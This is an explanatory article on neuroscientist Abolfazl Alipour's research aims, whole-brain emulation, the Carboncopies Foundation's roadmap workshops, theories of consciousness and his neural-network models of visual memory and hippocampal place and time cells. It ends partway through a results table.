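# Abolfazl Alipour on consciousness, brain emulation and neural recording

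## Alipour's training, research aims and connection with the Carboncopies Foundation

Abolfazl Alipour is a neuroscientist who trained in pharmacy in Iran and then entered a double doctoral programme in psychology and neuroscience at Indiana University Bloomington. Alipour studies how neurons represent information and how their activity produces conscious experience. Both questions are relevant to whole-brain emulation, the proposal to build a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does.

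In *Abolfazl Alipour*, a profile at Indiana's Perception and Neuroimaging (PAN) Lab, Alipour states a professional goal of finding "principles that we need to know for building sentient machines" and using them to "transfer information from biological brains into those machines". Alipour's profile at the university's Newman Memory Lab, also titled *Abolfazl Alipour*, gives the goal in almost the same words.

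Alipour says four questions drive the research: how the activity of neurons gives rise to phenomenal experience (the felt side of seeing a colour or hearing a tone), how neurons represent information, what connects sensory processing with motor control, and whether some fundamental principle governs all of these processes. Alipour thinks the answers matter because they will let people build artificial systems that can be sentient. Alipour doesn't define "sentient", but given the first question it presumably means able to have experiences, not only to behave intelligently.

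This rests on the large assumption that a machine made of quite different material can have whatever gives a brain its experience. Alipour seems comfortable with that assumption. The Newman Lab profile ends with an invitation to other researchers to discuss how neurons code and transfer information and "how we can recreate them in artificial substrates". It also mentions one candidate for a general principle, the hypothesis that consciousness occurs when groups of neurons undergo a critical phase transition, an abrupt change in their collective behaviour at a threshold.

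The first half of the goal could be achieved without the second. Someone who knew the general principles could build a sentient machine that resembled nobody in particular, without using anything from an individual's brain. The second half is vaguer. Transferring information could mean copying a person's memories and habits in full, or reading out a few signals, which brain–computer interfaces already do. Alipour does not specify how much or what kind of information should be transferred, and does not use the term "whole-brain emulation" in either profile. The second half would require emulation if it means full copying, but that is an interpretation.

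### Education and laboratory work

Alipour earned a pharmacy doctorate at Shiraz University of Medical Sciences. Neurotree, an online database of academic lineages, lists the degree as a Pharm.D., the professional doctorate for pharmacists, and gives 2017 as the start of the Indiana programme (*Abolfazl Alipour, Pharm.D*).

The papers that Neurotree lists from 2013 to 2017 concern brain signals. In the first, Alipour and two colleagues developed a speller, a device that lets a person write by looking at letters on a screen. It relied on steady-state visual evoked potentials. When someone watches a light that flickers at a fixed rate, the visual cortex produces electrical activity at the same rate, so a computer can identify which of several flickering targets the person is watching. The speller therefore transfers information from a biological brain to a machine, but only about which letter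 the user wants.

A 2016 paper was more closely related to conscious experience. Alipour and colleagues studied a bistable motion task, in which a viewer's perception of a display alternates between two impressions of movement. Such displays are useful for research on consciousness because the experience changes while the stimulus stays the same. The researchers examined the coupling between slow theta waves and much faster gamma waves as a possible means of communication between groups of neurons. The 2017 paper used quantitative electroencephalography, a numerical analysis of voltages at the scalp, to look for correlates of decision-making in a well-trained eight-year-old chess player. Because the study had only one subject, it can suggest ideas about decision-making but cannot establish much about people in general.

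At Indiana, Alipour has worked with at least three laboratories. In the Newman Memory Lab, Alipour was interested in neural coding and information transfer in the hippocampus and connected regions. The hippocampus matters for both memory and navigation. In psychologist Thomas James's PAN Lab, Alipour built neural networks. Alipour tested those networks' predictions in the Beggs Lab, part of the neuroscience programme, using large-scale in vitro recording, which measures the activity of many neurons at once in tissue outside the body. A network can predict a signal very well by means that no brain uses, and recordings from living neurons can help detect this.

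Alipour describes hierarchical echo state networks, which predict signals that vary over space and time. An echo state network is a recurrent neural network, meaning that its state carries information from earlier inputs. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and training changes only the connections that lead to the output. The hierarchical version stacks several such networks. Alipour names predictive coding and canonical microcircuits as inspirations. Predictive coding is the theory that each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below it and receives back the errors in its predictions. Canonical microcircuits are patterns of wiring that recur, with variations, across the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

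Neither profile has a date, so the order in which Alipour joined the laboratories is unclear. A later source is Alipour, James and colleagues' *Self-supervised learning of scale-invariant neural representations of space and time*, which presents a model of hippocampal cells and was accepted for publication by the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience*. It still lists Alipour's affiliations as Indiana's neuroscience programme and psychology department, and it cites research from 2023, so the manuscript dates from that year or later. *Abolfazl Alipour*, a profile on Loop, the publisher Frontiers' network for researchers, lists Alipour as a doctoral student and research assistant at Indiana. This profile is also undated, and researchers often leave such profiles untouched for years, so it is weak evidence of what Alipour does now.

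### Whole-brain emulation and the 2008 roadmap

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of whole-brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Matching the internal causal dynamics means that each internal state leads to the next as it does in the original brain. Reproducing a person's answers is not enough, because a good impersonator can do that without going through the person's thoughts. The modeller chooses the level of detail, and might treat each neuron as a simple unit that fires or stays silent, or might model the chemistry of its membrane.

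A brain model, unlike an emulation, simulates how brains of some kind work without copying any individual. Its builders may set the connections from averages over many animals or let training set them. Alipour uses training, so his networks are brain models by this definition. A good brain model of the rat hippocampus would show how rats remember where they found food. An emulation of one particular rat, running in a simulated cage, should head for the corner where that rat found food last week. In the Carboncopies Foundation's workshop announcement *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 7*, the organisers make the same distinction when they give the ultimate goal as "animal-specific or patient-specific emulation".

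The distinction between the two is smallest for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Carboncopies Foundation's *Events*, a list of the foundation's workshops, describes these neurons as always connected in the same way. If that were strictly true, a wiring diagram from one worm would work for all of them. But worms can learn, so two worms with the same wiring may still respond differently to the same smell. To emulate one of them, a modeller would have to find out what that worm had learned.

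Writers on the subject also disagree about how much "emulation" implies. In *Transcending Biology*, Wiley (2018) defines emulation as a working model that recreates a person's distinct mental functions. Mind uploading adds the interpretation that the person's identity, and perhaps life, has continued. In *Where We Go From Here*, Koene (2019) links the two more closely, describing emulation as "the process for mind uploading", which recreates the specific functions of a brain to produce a mind with particular characteristics, memories and experiences.

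These definitions require different evidence. Engineers could, in principle, show that a model meets Zanichelli and colleagues' definition by comparing its activity with the brain's. To show that it meets Koene's, they would also need grounds for believing that the model has experiences, and comparing activity provides those grounds only when combined with a theory of what produces experience. Alipour's first research question is about what produces experience, which is the main reason Alipour's views on consciousness matter for emulation.

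Most of this discussion goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report grew out of a workshop that the institute held on 26 and 27 May 2007 for invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), described emulation as a formidable engineering and research problem, but one with an apparently well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology could reach.

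Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three tasks:

- Scanning: obtaining the necessary information from a physical brain.
- Interpretation: turning the scan into a model, which involves identifying the cells and their connections in the images and estimating how each of them behaves.
- Simulation: running the resulting model on a computer.

The tasks depend on one another. If a scan misses some property of the synapses, the people interpreting it have to guess at that property, and a more detailed model takes more computing power to run.

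Popular accounts still use this scheme. Liu and Writer's animated video script, *how to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, mainly follows the 2008 report. Specialists have since revised the scheme. Zanichelli and colleagues name three core capabilities: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation together with embodiment, which means connecting the emulated brain to a real or simulated body. Recording is now a separate capability from mapping structure. This suits Alipour's background better than the older division did, because Alipour's experimental work has been in recording, not in imaging brain tissue.

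### The Carboncopies Foundation and its workshops

The Carboncopies Foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), describes it as a research and education non-profit that specialises in the science and development of whole-brain emulation. Volunteers do all of its work. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and co-founder, is its president and chief science officer, and its board includes Kenneth Hayworth, who also heads the Brain Preservation Foundation. Neither the foundation's *Meet Our Team*, as it stood in July 2026, nor its events list documents a role for Alipour. The first does not include Alipour among the board members, team members or advisers, and the second names no speakers for the foundation's roadmap workshops.

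The foundation's workshops nevertheless addressed several questions on which Alipour's goal depends. Between June 2019 and December 2020 it held six workshops on updating the Oxford roadmap, and a seventh followed. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Research*, part of the reason was that the idea of emulation had spread well beyond specialists since 2008, into newspapers and films. For several of the workshops, the organisers recorded interviews with guests and then held a live online panel with questions from the public.

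The opening session, on 1 June 2019, reviewed the 2008 report and the progress since. For the next session, on 21 September, the organisers planned to ask their guests how they would build an emulation with the technologies they expected to have within a decade. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 2* identified the difficulty as getting from a finished set of images to a working emulation of the same tissue, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's task of interpretation. The organisers admitted that, more than ten years after the 2008 report, the next steps were "still not well defined".

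Consciousness was a major issue in that discussion and became the subject of the third workshop, on 14 December 2019. Carboncopies Foundation's *Consciousness* (2019) proposed to discuss how to define consciousness, how to measure it, where in the human brain it resides and how an emulated brain could generate it. The organisers hoped that a clear understanding of its neural correlates, the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience, would add a key component to the roadmap. Such an understanding would help more with the first three questions than with the fourth, because correlates found in living brains don't show whether the same pattern in a computer would also be accompanied by experience.

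The fourth workshop, on 15 March 2020, covered personal identity and whether it can survive uploading. Carboncopies Foundation's *Media* features a 2015 paper on this question that compares two procedures. In gradual replacement, surgeons would swap a brain's parts for artificial ones a few at a time. In scan-and-copy, engineers would scan the brain and build the emulation separately. Many people feel that they would survive the first but not the second. The paper argues that the two are equivalent with respect to identity. Even if that is correct, it doesn't establish whether a person would survive either procedure.

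On 20 September 2020 the foundation discussed how much detail an emulation needs. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) described this as a question of scale separation, a boundary above which the emulator must reproduce function carefully and below which it can replace the mechanism. The organisers' example was a Nintendo emulator on a PC, which has to reproduce the console's bitwise operations, input and output, but not its circuits or the quality of their silicon. The comparison fits the brain less well, because engineers designed the console so that its software would not depend on the fine physics of the chip, and nobody designed neurons that way. The organisers treated the existence of a satisfactory boundary as a hypothesis for discussion.

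The sixth workshop, on 20 December 2020, and the seventh covered neural modelling, particularly fitting, which means finding parameter values that make a model behave like the recorded brain. The Carboncopies Foundation warned that the time and data needed for fitting tend to grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A modeller who tries ten values for each parameter has 100 combinations to test with two parameters and ten billion with ten. Some methods avoid testing every combination, but a model of a whole brain would have an extraordinarily large number of parameters, so the organisers asked how best to divide the job into parts that modellers could finish in a reasonable time. Because every brain region receives input from others, parts that behave correctly when fitted alone may not do so once joined.

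## Alipour's view of consciousness and what it implies for emulated minds

Even a perfectly fitted model of a brain would not settle whether the emulation has any experiences. Alipour's published view on this consists of two short statements in the Newman Lab profile. One is that experience "seems to be nothing more than binding of representations". The other is the hypothesis that consciousness happens when groups of neurons undergo a critical phase transition. Alipour calls the hypothesis "another angle" on the problem, so it seems to be more a research plan than a settled theory.

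Alipour has also discussed emulation in public. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, lists Alipour as a board member of the Carboncopies foundation and a panelist at its 16 March 2019 workshop. Wiley summarises the guests' interviews but none of Alipour's remarks, so the profile remains the best source on Alipour's views.

### Experience as binding

When someone watches a red ball roll to the left, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion. The person nevertheless sees one thing, and sees the red as belonging to the ball. Neuroscientists call this linking of features binding. Alipour claims that experience consists of the linking, so once a brain has bound its representations, no further step adds experience. In the profile, Alipour equates binding with the "transfer of coded information", which explains why someone interested in consciousness would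 study coding in the hippocampus.

One popular proposal is that the brain binds features through synchrony, with distant groups of neurons firing in step and briefly acting as a unit. *Bi-Stable Perception* (2022), a review of research on ambiguous displays, gives the example of a large letter T made of small x's. A viewer can see the T, a single x or just a pattern of lines, although the image stays the same. The review also describes an experiment in which people detected masked words about half the time. Long-range synchrony in the gamma band (fast rhythms above roughly 30 cycles a second) was greater for the words they perceived. This result links coordination between brain areas to conscious perception, but it is far from enough to show that experience is "nothing more than" such coordination.

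The claim also seems to attribute experience to too many things. A telephone line transfers coded information. A program that labels a video "red ball, moving left" also combines colour, shape and motion, yet few people would say it experiences the ball. Alipour could accept that the program has a little experience, or could add a condition that brains meet and the program doesn't. The phase-transition hypothesis might provide such a condition.

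### Consciousness as a phase transition

Near a critical threshold, a small change in the strength of the connections between neurons can change the behaviour of the whole network. Suppose each neuron that fires causes, on average, σ others to fire a moment later, and stronger connections raise σ. If 100 neurons are active now, about 100 × σⁿ will be active after n steps. With σ at 0.9, only about 12 are active after 20 steps and the activity is dying out. With σ at 1.1, there are about 670 and the number is growing. The threshold is at exactly 1, where activity stays level on average and a single neuron can set off a cascade of almost any size.

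WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* explains the same idea with a sand pile, which grows steeper with each added grain until it reaches a critical angle and avalanches. The article presents biologist Keith Hengen and physicist Woodrow Shew's theory that brains must reach criticality to think, remember and learn. Their theory concerns brain function and disease, so it could be right even if criticality had nothing to do with experience. *The concrit framework* connects criticality to consciousness. It proposes that being near a critical point makes a network's internal representations richer and the network more sensitive to its own state, and that this could give rival theories of consciousness a common mechanism.

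These proposals place the brain near a threshold, but Alipour writes that neurons "undergo" a transition, which means crossing one. A brain could stay near a threshold for a whole waking day, whereas a crossing happens at a particular moment. Either consciousness begins at the crossing and lasts as long as the new phase does, as water stays frozen, or the brain has to cross repeatedly. *Evolutionary Advantages of Stimulus-Driven EEG Phase Transitions in the Upper Cortical Layers* favours the second reading, reporting that organised patterns in the cortex collapse several times a second and that some researchers interpret the wave that spreads from each collapse as a momentary perceptual experience. Alipour's single sentence is compatible with either reading.

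On any reading, criticality alone can't be enough for consciousness, or sand piles would be conscious. Slices of rat cortex are a more telling example. In 2003 Dietmar Plenz and John Beggs, in whose laboratory Alipour later worked, reported that activity in these slices spreads in cascades of the sizes expected near σ = 1. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a slice of cortex in a dish has experiences. Binding is an obvious candidate for what is missing, since a slice cut off from eyes and ears has no sights or sounds to bind.

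The two ideas can fit together, but only if Alipour weakens one of them. Experience would consist of binding, and the transition would be the condition under which a brain can bind information from distant regions. If experience is nothing more than binding, the transition is only the brain's way of achieving it, and a machine that bound information by other means would also have experience. If the transition is indispensable, experience must involve something besides binding.

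In the profile, Alipour puts the phrase "consciousness as a state of matter" in quotation marks. It is the title of a 2014 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Alipour doesn't mention. Tegmark asks what would distinguish conscious matter, which he calls "perceptronium", from solids, liquids and gases, and proposes principles such as the ability to store information and to integrate it into a whole. On his approach, many different substances could in principle be conscious, just as many can be liquid, which would suit Alipour's aims. But Tegmark defines the state by how matter handles information and mentions criticality only as an interesting link, so the claim that consciousness *happens when* neurons undergo a transition goes beyond his paper. Tegmark also found a difficulty for any theory that relies on integration. He calculated that a standard type of memory network with as many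 neurons as a human brain would integrate only about 37 bits of information, far less than a glance around a room seems to contain.

### Alipour's experiments on ambiguous displays

A bistable display lets a researcher separate the brain's response to a stimulus from the experience of it, because the experience changes while the stimulus stays the same. In a common version, two pairs of lights, each at diagonally opposite corners of a square, flash in turn. People see the lights jump either up and down or from side to side. According to *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, each hemisphere can process vertical motion in its own half of the visual field, but horizontal motion requires the two hemispheres to combine what they receive.

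In a later paper, *Top-down predictions influence binocular rivalry through beta band rhythms*, some of the same researchers (Mojdehfarahbakhsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2019) summarised Alipour and colleagues' 2016 bistable-motion study in one sentence, without an effect size. They wrote that the study concluded that theta–gamma coupling can support communication between the hemispheres, as measured at parietal channels, towards the back of the head. This fits an earlier experiment, *Rhythms of Consciousness*, in which gamma activity rose and fell with the phase of theta when viewers' perception switched. In *Theta-gamma coupling binds visual perceptual features in an associative memory task*, Köster, Finger and colleagues (2018) linked the same coupling to the binding of visual features when people memorised combinations of objects and colours.

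None of this shows that the coupling carries messages. Sheremet and Qin (2025), in *Theta-gamma coupling*, define cross-frequency coupling as a statistical correlation, and they produced gamma oscillations in a simulated population of neurons just by driving it with a slow theta rhythm. Such populations may therefore show coupling under a slow input whether or not they are communicating. Coupling can also be an artefact, because a sharp edge in a recording contains many frequencies at once. Sharp waves that recur at the theta rate, about 4 to 8 times a second, can therefore look like bursts of gamma. *Untangling cross-frequency coupling in neuroscience* (2014) cites work by Kramer, Tort and Kopell on this kind of spurious coupling.

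A more basic limit is that the viewer is always conscious of either vertical or horizontal motion. The task can help explain why someone experiences one thing and not another, but without an unconscious condition it can't answer Alipour's larger question of what makes the difference between having experiences and having none.

Stimulation experiments come closer to testing cause. *Selective Modulation of Interhemispheric Functional Connectivity by HD-tACS Shapes Perception* first established, in 14 people, that gamma rhythms in the two hemispheres were about 9.5% more coherent when viewers saw horizontal motion. The researchers also applied weak alternating currents to the two hemispheres, either in step or in opposition, to see whether this would change what people saw. In an experiment by Strüber and colleagues, described in *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, gamma stimulation in opposition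 reduced the share of time in which people saw horizontal motion, as expected, but coherence between the hemispheres increased afterwards. It should have decreased if coherence causes people to see horizontal motion.

In the 2019 paper, Alipour and colleagues studied expectation. They showed each participant gratings that rotated by 45 degrees every 300 milliseconds, then gave the two eyes conflicting gratings, only one of which continued the rotation. Before the conflict, beta rhythms (15–30 cycles a second) over visual areas were stronger in trials where people went on to see the expected grating. The researchers interpret this as a sign of predictions travelling down from higher brain areas.

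The evidence is thin. Eleven men took part, but Mojdehfarahbakhsh and colleagues excluded seven because one eye dominated their perception, leaving four. The researchers report in the results section that the phase lag between a frontal and a visual sensor increased from −1 to +16 degrees, but in the abstract they describe it as diminished. They also compared 16 pairs of sensors and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 would still be 56%.

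### Whether a simulated transition would be enough

If Alipour's hypothesis is right and a conscious brain undergoes a phase transition, an emulation on an ordinary computer would reproduce that transition in its calculations. The main question for emulated minds is whether this would make the emulation conscious.

Physicists routinely simulate phase transitions. In the Ising model, a grid of numbers, each +1 or −1, represents the tiny magnets inside a piece of iron. Neighbouring numbers tend to match, and random flips represent the effect of heat. When the programmer lowers the simulated temperature past a threshold, most of the numbers settle on the same value. The simulation reproduces the mathematics of the transition, but a compass next to the computer doesn't move. A simulated pocket calculator, however, really does add. A simulation shares the properties of a system that depend only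 on its organisation, but merely describes those that depend on its physical material.

A neural transition can reasonably be grouped with the calculator. Freezing changes how water molecules are arranged, while the transition in the neural model changes how activity spreads from one neuron to the next, and σ can have the same value in an accurate emulation as in the brain. If consciousness depends on that pattern of spread, the emulation has what consciousness requires.

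The opposing argument is that simulated neurons don't act on each other as real ones do. A processor reads a number from memory, calculates and writes another number back. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, goes further and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so computation may not be enough. Alipour has stated a hope of recreating neural mechanisms "in artificial substrates", which is incompatible with the strictest version of Seth's view. But such a substrate need not be an ordinary computer. Engineers could build chips whose physical components excite one another as neurons do, and such a chip would undergo a transition of its own. The choice would affect the hardware an emulation needs much more than the data it needs from the brain.

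Size complicates either view. In physics, only an infinitely large system can have a perfectly sharp phase transition, and finite systems change more gradually. A human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, could come close to a sharp threshold, but *C. elegans*, with 302, could not. It is therefore unclear what the hypothesis implies for the worm, which is likely to be the first animal that researchers emulate.

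### Global workspace theory and integrated information theory

Two better-developed theories give opposite answers about emulation. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. It holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the systems for memory, speech, planning and so on. In the brain this involves "ignition", a sudden burst of self-sustaining activity that includes the prefrontal cortex. Ignition looks much like a phase transition, but according to the theory, the broadcasting is what makes information conscious, so an emulation that broadcast information in the same way would be conscious whatever hardware it ran on.

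Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. This degree is called Φ. Software has no Φ of its own, because only the hardware has physical causes and effects. Each transistor in a conventional processor interacts directly with only a few others, so the theory's supporters calculate that the processor's Φ is very low, whether it is running a spreadsheet or a flawless emulation of a human brain. They would expect the emulation to report rich experiences but have practically none. A chip with brain-like physical connections might have a higher Φ.

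In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. The team showed 256 participants faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography and, in patients who already had them for medical reasons, electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that activity and synchrony at the back of the cortex would last as long as the image did. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

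The results fit neither theory well. Activity in some posterior areas lasted as long as the image, but the sustained synchrony among them was missing. Prefrontal cortex carried information about only some features of what people saw, and there was generally no second ignition when the image vanished. The experiment couldn't settle the dispute over computers, because all its participants had biological brains. An integrated-information theorist and a workspace theorist could agree on every recording and still disagree about an emulation.

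This result has little bearing on the criticality view either. The participants were awake and saw the images clearly throughout, so if consciousness requires a phase transition, their brains were presumably already in the conscious phase in every trial. The missing second ignition is evidence only against one kind of transition at one moment. Comparisons between conscious and unconscious states are more relevant. In 2022 Daniel Toker and colleagues reported, from recordings of humans and macaques, that slow cortical activity is close to the boundary between stability and chaos during waking and moves away from it under anaesthesia and in generalised seizures. This supports a link between criticality and consciousness, but it is a correlation, and anaesthetics also alter many other things in the brain.

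### The dispute over building sentient machines

Alipour treats sentient machines as worth building. The main argument against building them deliberately is that they could suffer. An early emulation would probably have wrongly fitted parameters and perhaps no working body. It might be in distress and unable to say so, and its makers could run thousands of copies before they noticed. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

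Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, add that developers need to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration, and that precautions against one danger can worsen the other. For example, confining a system, deceiving it in tests and rewriting its goals are sensible precautions with a risky tool, but doing the same to a person would be seriously wrong.

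The best reply is that if experience really is just the binding of representations, engineers might produce a sentient machine without intending to, and nobody could tell without knowing the principles that Alipour wants to find. A ban on the research would also leave people unable to recognise a suffering machine that already existed. This is a good argument for studying how consciousness arises, but a much weaker one for building a conscious machine, since a researcher could use the same knowledge to avoid doing so.

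Consent offers a defence for creating emulations that isn't available for other sentient machines. A dying volunteer might prefer the risk of a bad emulation to certain death, and the emulation would remember having agreed. But the volunteer can only consent to a risk that someone can describe. An emulation in pain would also need a way to withdraw, which its makers would have to build and test before switching it on.

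## Alipour's models of visual memory and of place and time cells

Alipour's two main modelling papers are about how neurons represent information, not about consciousness. In both, Alipour and colleagues trained an artificial network on a task that researchers attribute to some part of the brain, then examined what had developed inside it. *Investigating the Computational Principles of Neural Dynamics Using Deep Learning Techniques*, a 2023 Indiana University thesis that covers both projects and is presumably Alipour's, explains that if the trained network comes to behave like the brain circuit, the resemblance is evidence that the circuit performs the same task. This evidence is weaker the more easily other tasks or design choices would have produced the same resemblance, and both papers are open to criticism on this point.

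### Memory in the two visual streams

Visual information leaves the primary visual cortex by two main routes. The ventral stream runs into the temporal lobe and supports object recognition. The dorsal stream runs into the parietal lobe and helps to judge space and guide movement. In one prominent version of this two-streams hypothesis, the dorsal stream works with absolute measurements, because a hand reaching for a cup has to open to the cup's real width. It makes those measurements only when the movement begins, so it needs almost no memory. The ventral stream works with relative measurements and can accumulate evidence for much longer. The thesis calls the claim about memory the "dorsal amnesia" sub-hypothesis.

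Alipour, Beggs and colleagues (2022), in *A computational examination of the two-streams hypothesis*, tested the claim by training identical recurrent networks on two tasks. The ventral stream's task was to classify an object correctly from any viewpoint, and the dorsal stream's was to determine the object's orientation or size. If the streams differ in memory because their tasks differ, networks trained on the ventral task should develop a longer memory than those trained on the dorsal task, even though the networks have no streams.

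The team used two kinds of network. One was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in which each unit has a store and several gates that control how much of the store to keep, what to add and what to pass on. Training adjusts the gates, so the network can hold one feature for a long time and drop another immediately. The other was a modified echo state network made of leaky integrators, units that keep a fixed fraction of their previous state at each step. After ten steps, about 35% of an input's trace remains if the fraction is 0.9, but only 0.1% if it is 0.5. In *Optimization and Applications of Echo State Networks with Leaky Integrator Neurons*, Jaeger, Lukoševičius and colleagues studied how such units could be used to match a network to the timing of its task. In Alipour's version, one coefficient set the memory of the entire network.

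The LSTM results supported the hypothesis, as recognising objects took a longer memory than judging their orientation or size. To find the cause, the team compared objects whose parts could hide one another with objects whose parts could not. They also defined the classes either by visual similarity or by the objects' names. The networks needed more memory when features could be hidden and when visual similarity defined the classes. The researchers suggest that memory lets a network fill in features between viewpoints. For example, a mug's handle may be hidden from the front, but a network with memory can still use the handle from an earlier view.

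On this explanation, the memory demand depends partly on the objects. The same could be true of the dorsal task, since it is hard to tell which way a mug is turned when its handle is hidden. The results of the comparison may therefore reflect the features each task happened to need more than they reflect recognition and action in general.

The echo state network mostly failed to reproduce the LSTM result, succeeding only under some conditions. Alipour and colleagues suggest that a single memory coefficient and fixed internal connections leave it unable to make fine adjustments. That is plausible, but in a 2020 preprint of the same study, the echo state network gave clearer support than the LSTM. It needed a longer memory for objects than for orientation, while the LSTM showed that difference only with larger datasets. The echo state network already had its rigid design in 2020, so rigidity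 alone can't explain why its later result was weaker. The tasks also changed, since the preprint used only orientation and the published version added size.

The support would be much stronger if both architectures had succeeded in the same version, rather than one in each. The LSTM deserves more weight because training can fit its memory to the task, but the published evidence is best read as showing that recognition can favour a longer memory in some networks with some objects. The thesis abstract says that the results corroborate dorsal amnesia but doesn't mention the echo state network. Giving each unit in that network its own coefficient would test the team's explanation directly. If rigidity was the problem, the network should then reproduce the LSTM's result.

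### Other explanations for separate pathways

The hypothesis has also become harder to state since researchers first proposed it. In *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, Han and Sereno (2024) review evidence that some dorsal areas respond to shape and some ventral areas to location, and that each stream contains several separate subpathways. *A fresh look at the two visual streams* reports that the streams no longer appear to be isolated systems. This matters for consciousness too, because the paper criticises an account that divides "vision for perception" from "vision for action" and is known in philosophy for giving conscious experience a counter-intuitive role in controlling actions. If the streams constantly exchange information, a difference in memory between two separately trained networks can't be applied to them directly.

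The general idea that tasks shape the streams has better support. *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation* (2023) describes a network with one branch that learned where to look and another that learned what was there. Unlike the LSTM study, this one checked its network against brain activity, recorded from people watching the same film. The "where" branch matched the dorsal stream better and the "what" branch the ventral stream, mainly because of what each had learned to do.

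Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026), in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, asked why a brain would separate the streams. They trained networks of equal capacity to name an object's category and find the points at which to grasp it, using about 150,000 images of some 450 objects. Networks that split into two pathways in their later layers learned to grasp faster than single-pathway networks and categorised just as well. With entirely new categories of object, only the split network still improved more at grasping than a network trained on grasping alone. The split reduced interference between the two tasks in the later layers.

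These convolutional networks processed still images and didn't need to remember earlier views. Separate pathways were useful anyway, so a difference in memory isn't necessary to explain why the pathways exist. The difference in memory could still result from the separation, because separate pathways can each adopt whatever memory suits their task.

### Measuring distance with leaky integrators

The model of place and time cells begins with a population of leaky integrators with many different decay rates, which the echo state network lacked. Place cells fire when an animal is at a particular location, and time cells fire at a particular delay after an event. Many hippocampal neurons respond to both place and time, which suggests a common mechanism.

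Both kinds of cell also become less precise at longer times and distances. Time cells that peak later fire for longer. Place cells that peak at greater distances have wider fields when an animal can't rely on sight and must track its position from its own movement, a process called path integration. In a scale-invariant population, the width of a field is proportional to the time or distance at which the cell peaks, so if the cell that peaks at 20 cm has a field 6 cm wide, the cell that peaks at 100 cm has one 30 cm wide. This corresponds to Weber's law in perception, under which errors grow in proportion to the quantity judged. Someone who is typically wrong by one second about a ten-second interval will be wrong by about six seconds about a minute.

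On a logarithmic axis, all these fields have the same width. Doubling every distance adds log 2 to each position on that axis, so the pattern of activity shifts without changing shape. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* (2022) reports logarithmic compression in rodent time cells.

In the place-cell paper, Alipour and colleagues took the equation for their input units from a 2014 model by Marc Howard and others:

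dF/dt = v(−sF + f)

F is the unit's activity, f is a brief input when the animal touches a landmark such as the end wall, v is the animal's velocity and s sets how quickly that activity decays. After the landmark, f is zero and activity falls at the rate vsF. When the animal moves faster, activity decays faster, but the animal also covers the distance sooner. The two effects cancel, so F = e^(−sx), where x is the distance from the landmark.

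In a unit with s = 0.01 per millimetre, activity falls from 1 to 0.37 as a rat runs 100 mm, whether the rat takes two seconds at 50 mm/s or one second at 100 mm/s. If the rat stops, v is zero and the activity stays constant. If the rat turns back, v is negative and the activity rises, reaching 0.61 at 50 mm. If v is held at 1 regardless of how the animal moves, the same unit's activity tracks elapsed time instead, which is how one model can produce both place cells and time cells.

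A unit like this is most active at the wall and has no preferred location further along. Subtracting one decay from another creates a preferred location. With s at 0.01 and 0.02, the difference e^(−0.01x) − e^(−0.02x) is zero at the wall, peaks at about 69 mm and then fades. Halving both rates moves the peak to about 139 mm and doubles the width of the bump. Howard's model produced sharper bumps by combining neighbouring units in a high-order derivative, with weights calculated by hand. Alipour and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn those weights.

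### Learning the weights

They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. It had 100 leaky integrators, usually 100 intermediate units, and 100 output units. They hoped place cells would form in the intermediate layer. Training reduced the squared difference between output and input. They did not give the network the animal's location or specify what a place cell should look like.

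In the thesis, Alipour connects this design with predictive coding, arguing that the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex predict their inputs and that an autoencoder is a reasonable first approximation of this. The approximation is loose because the network reconstructs its present input. It can't have learned what tends to come next, since the order of the training samples made no difference.

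The training data represented random positions on a 180 cm track. With every input unit connected to every intermediate unit, the network reconstructed its inputs well, but many intermediate units stayed silent or decayed, and most of those that peaked did so in the same narrow part of the track. The team then tried a sparsity penalty to control the layer's average activity. They also tried local connections, which linked each intermediate unit to at most 19 neighbouring input units. Finally, they made all the intermediate units share the same 19 weights, with each unit applying them to its own neighbourhood. This cut the trainable weights between the two layers from 10,000 to 19, although the connections to the output layer still had 10,000.

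| Connections into the intermediate layer | Trainable weights | Place cells, mean of three runs | Correlation of width with distance | Range of correlations across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to all | 10,000 | 17 | 0.81 | 0.47 to 0.98 |
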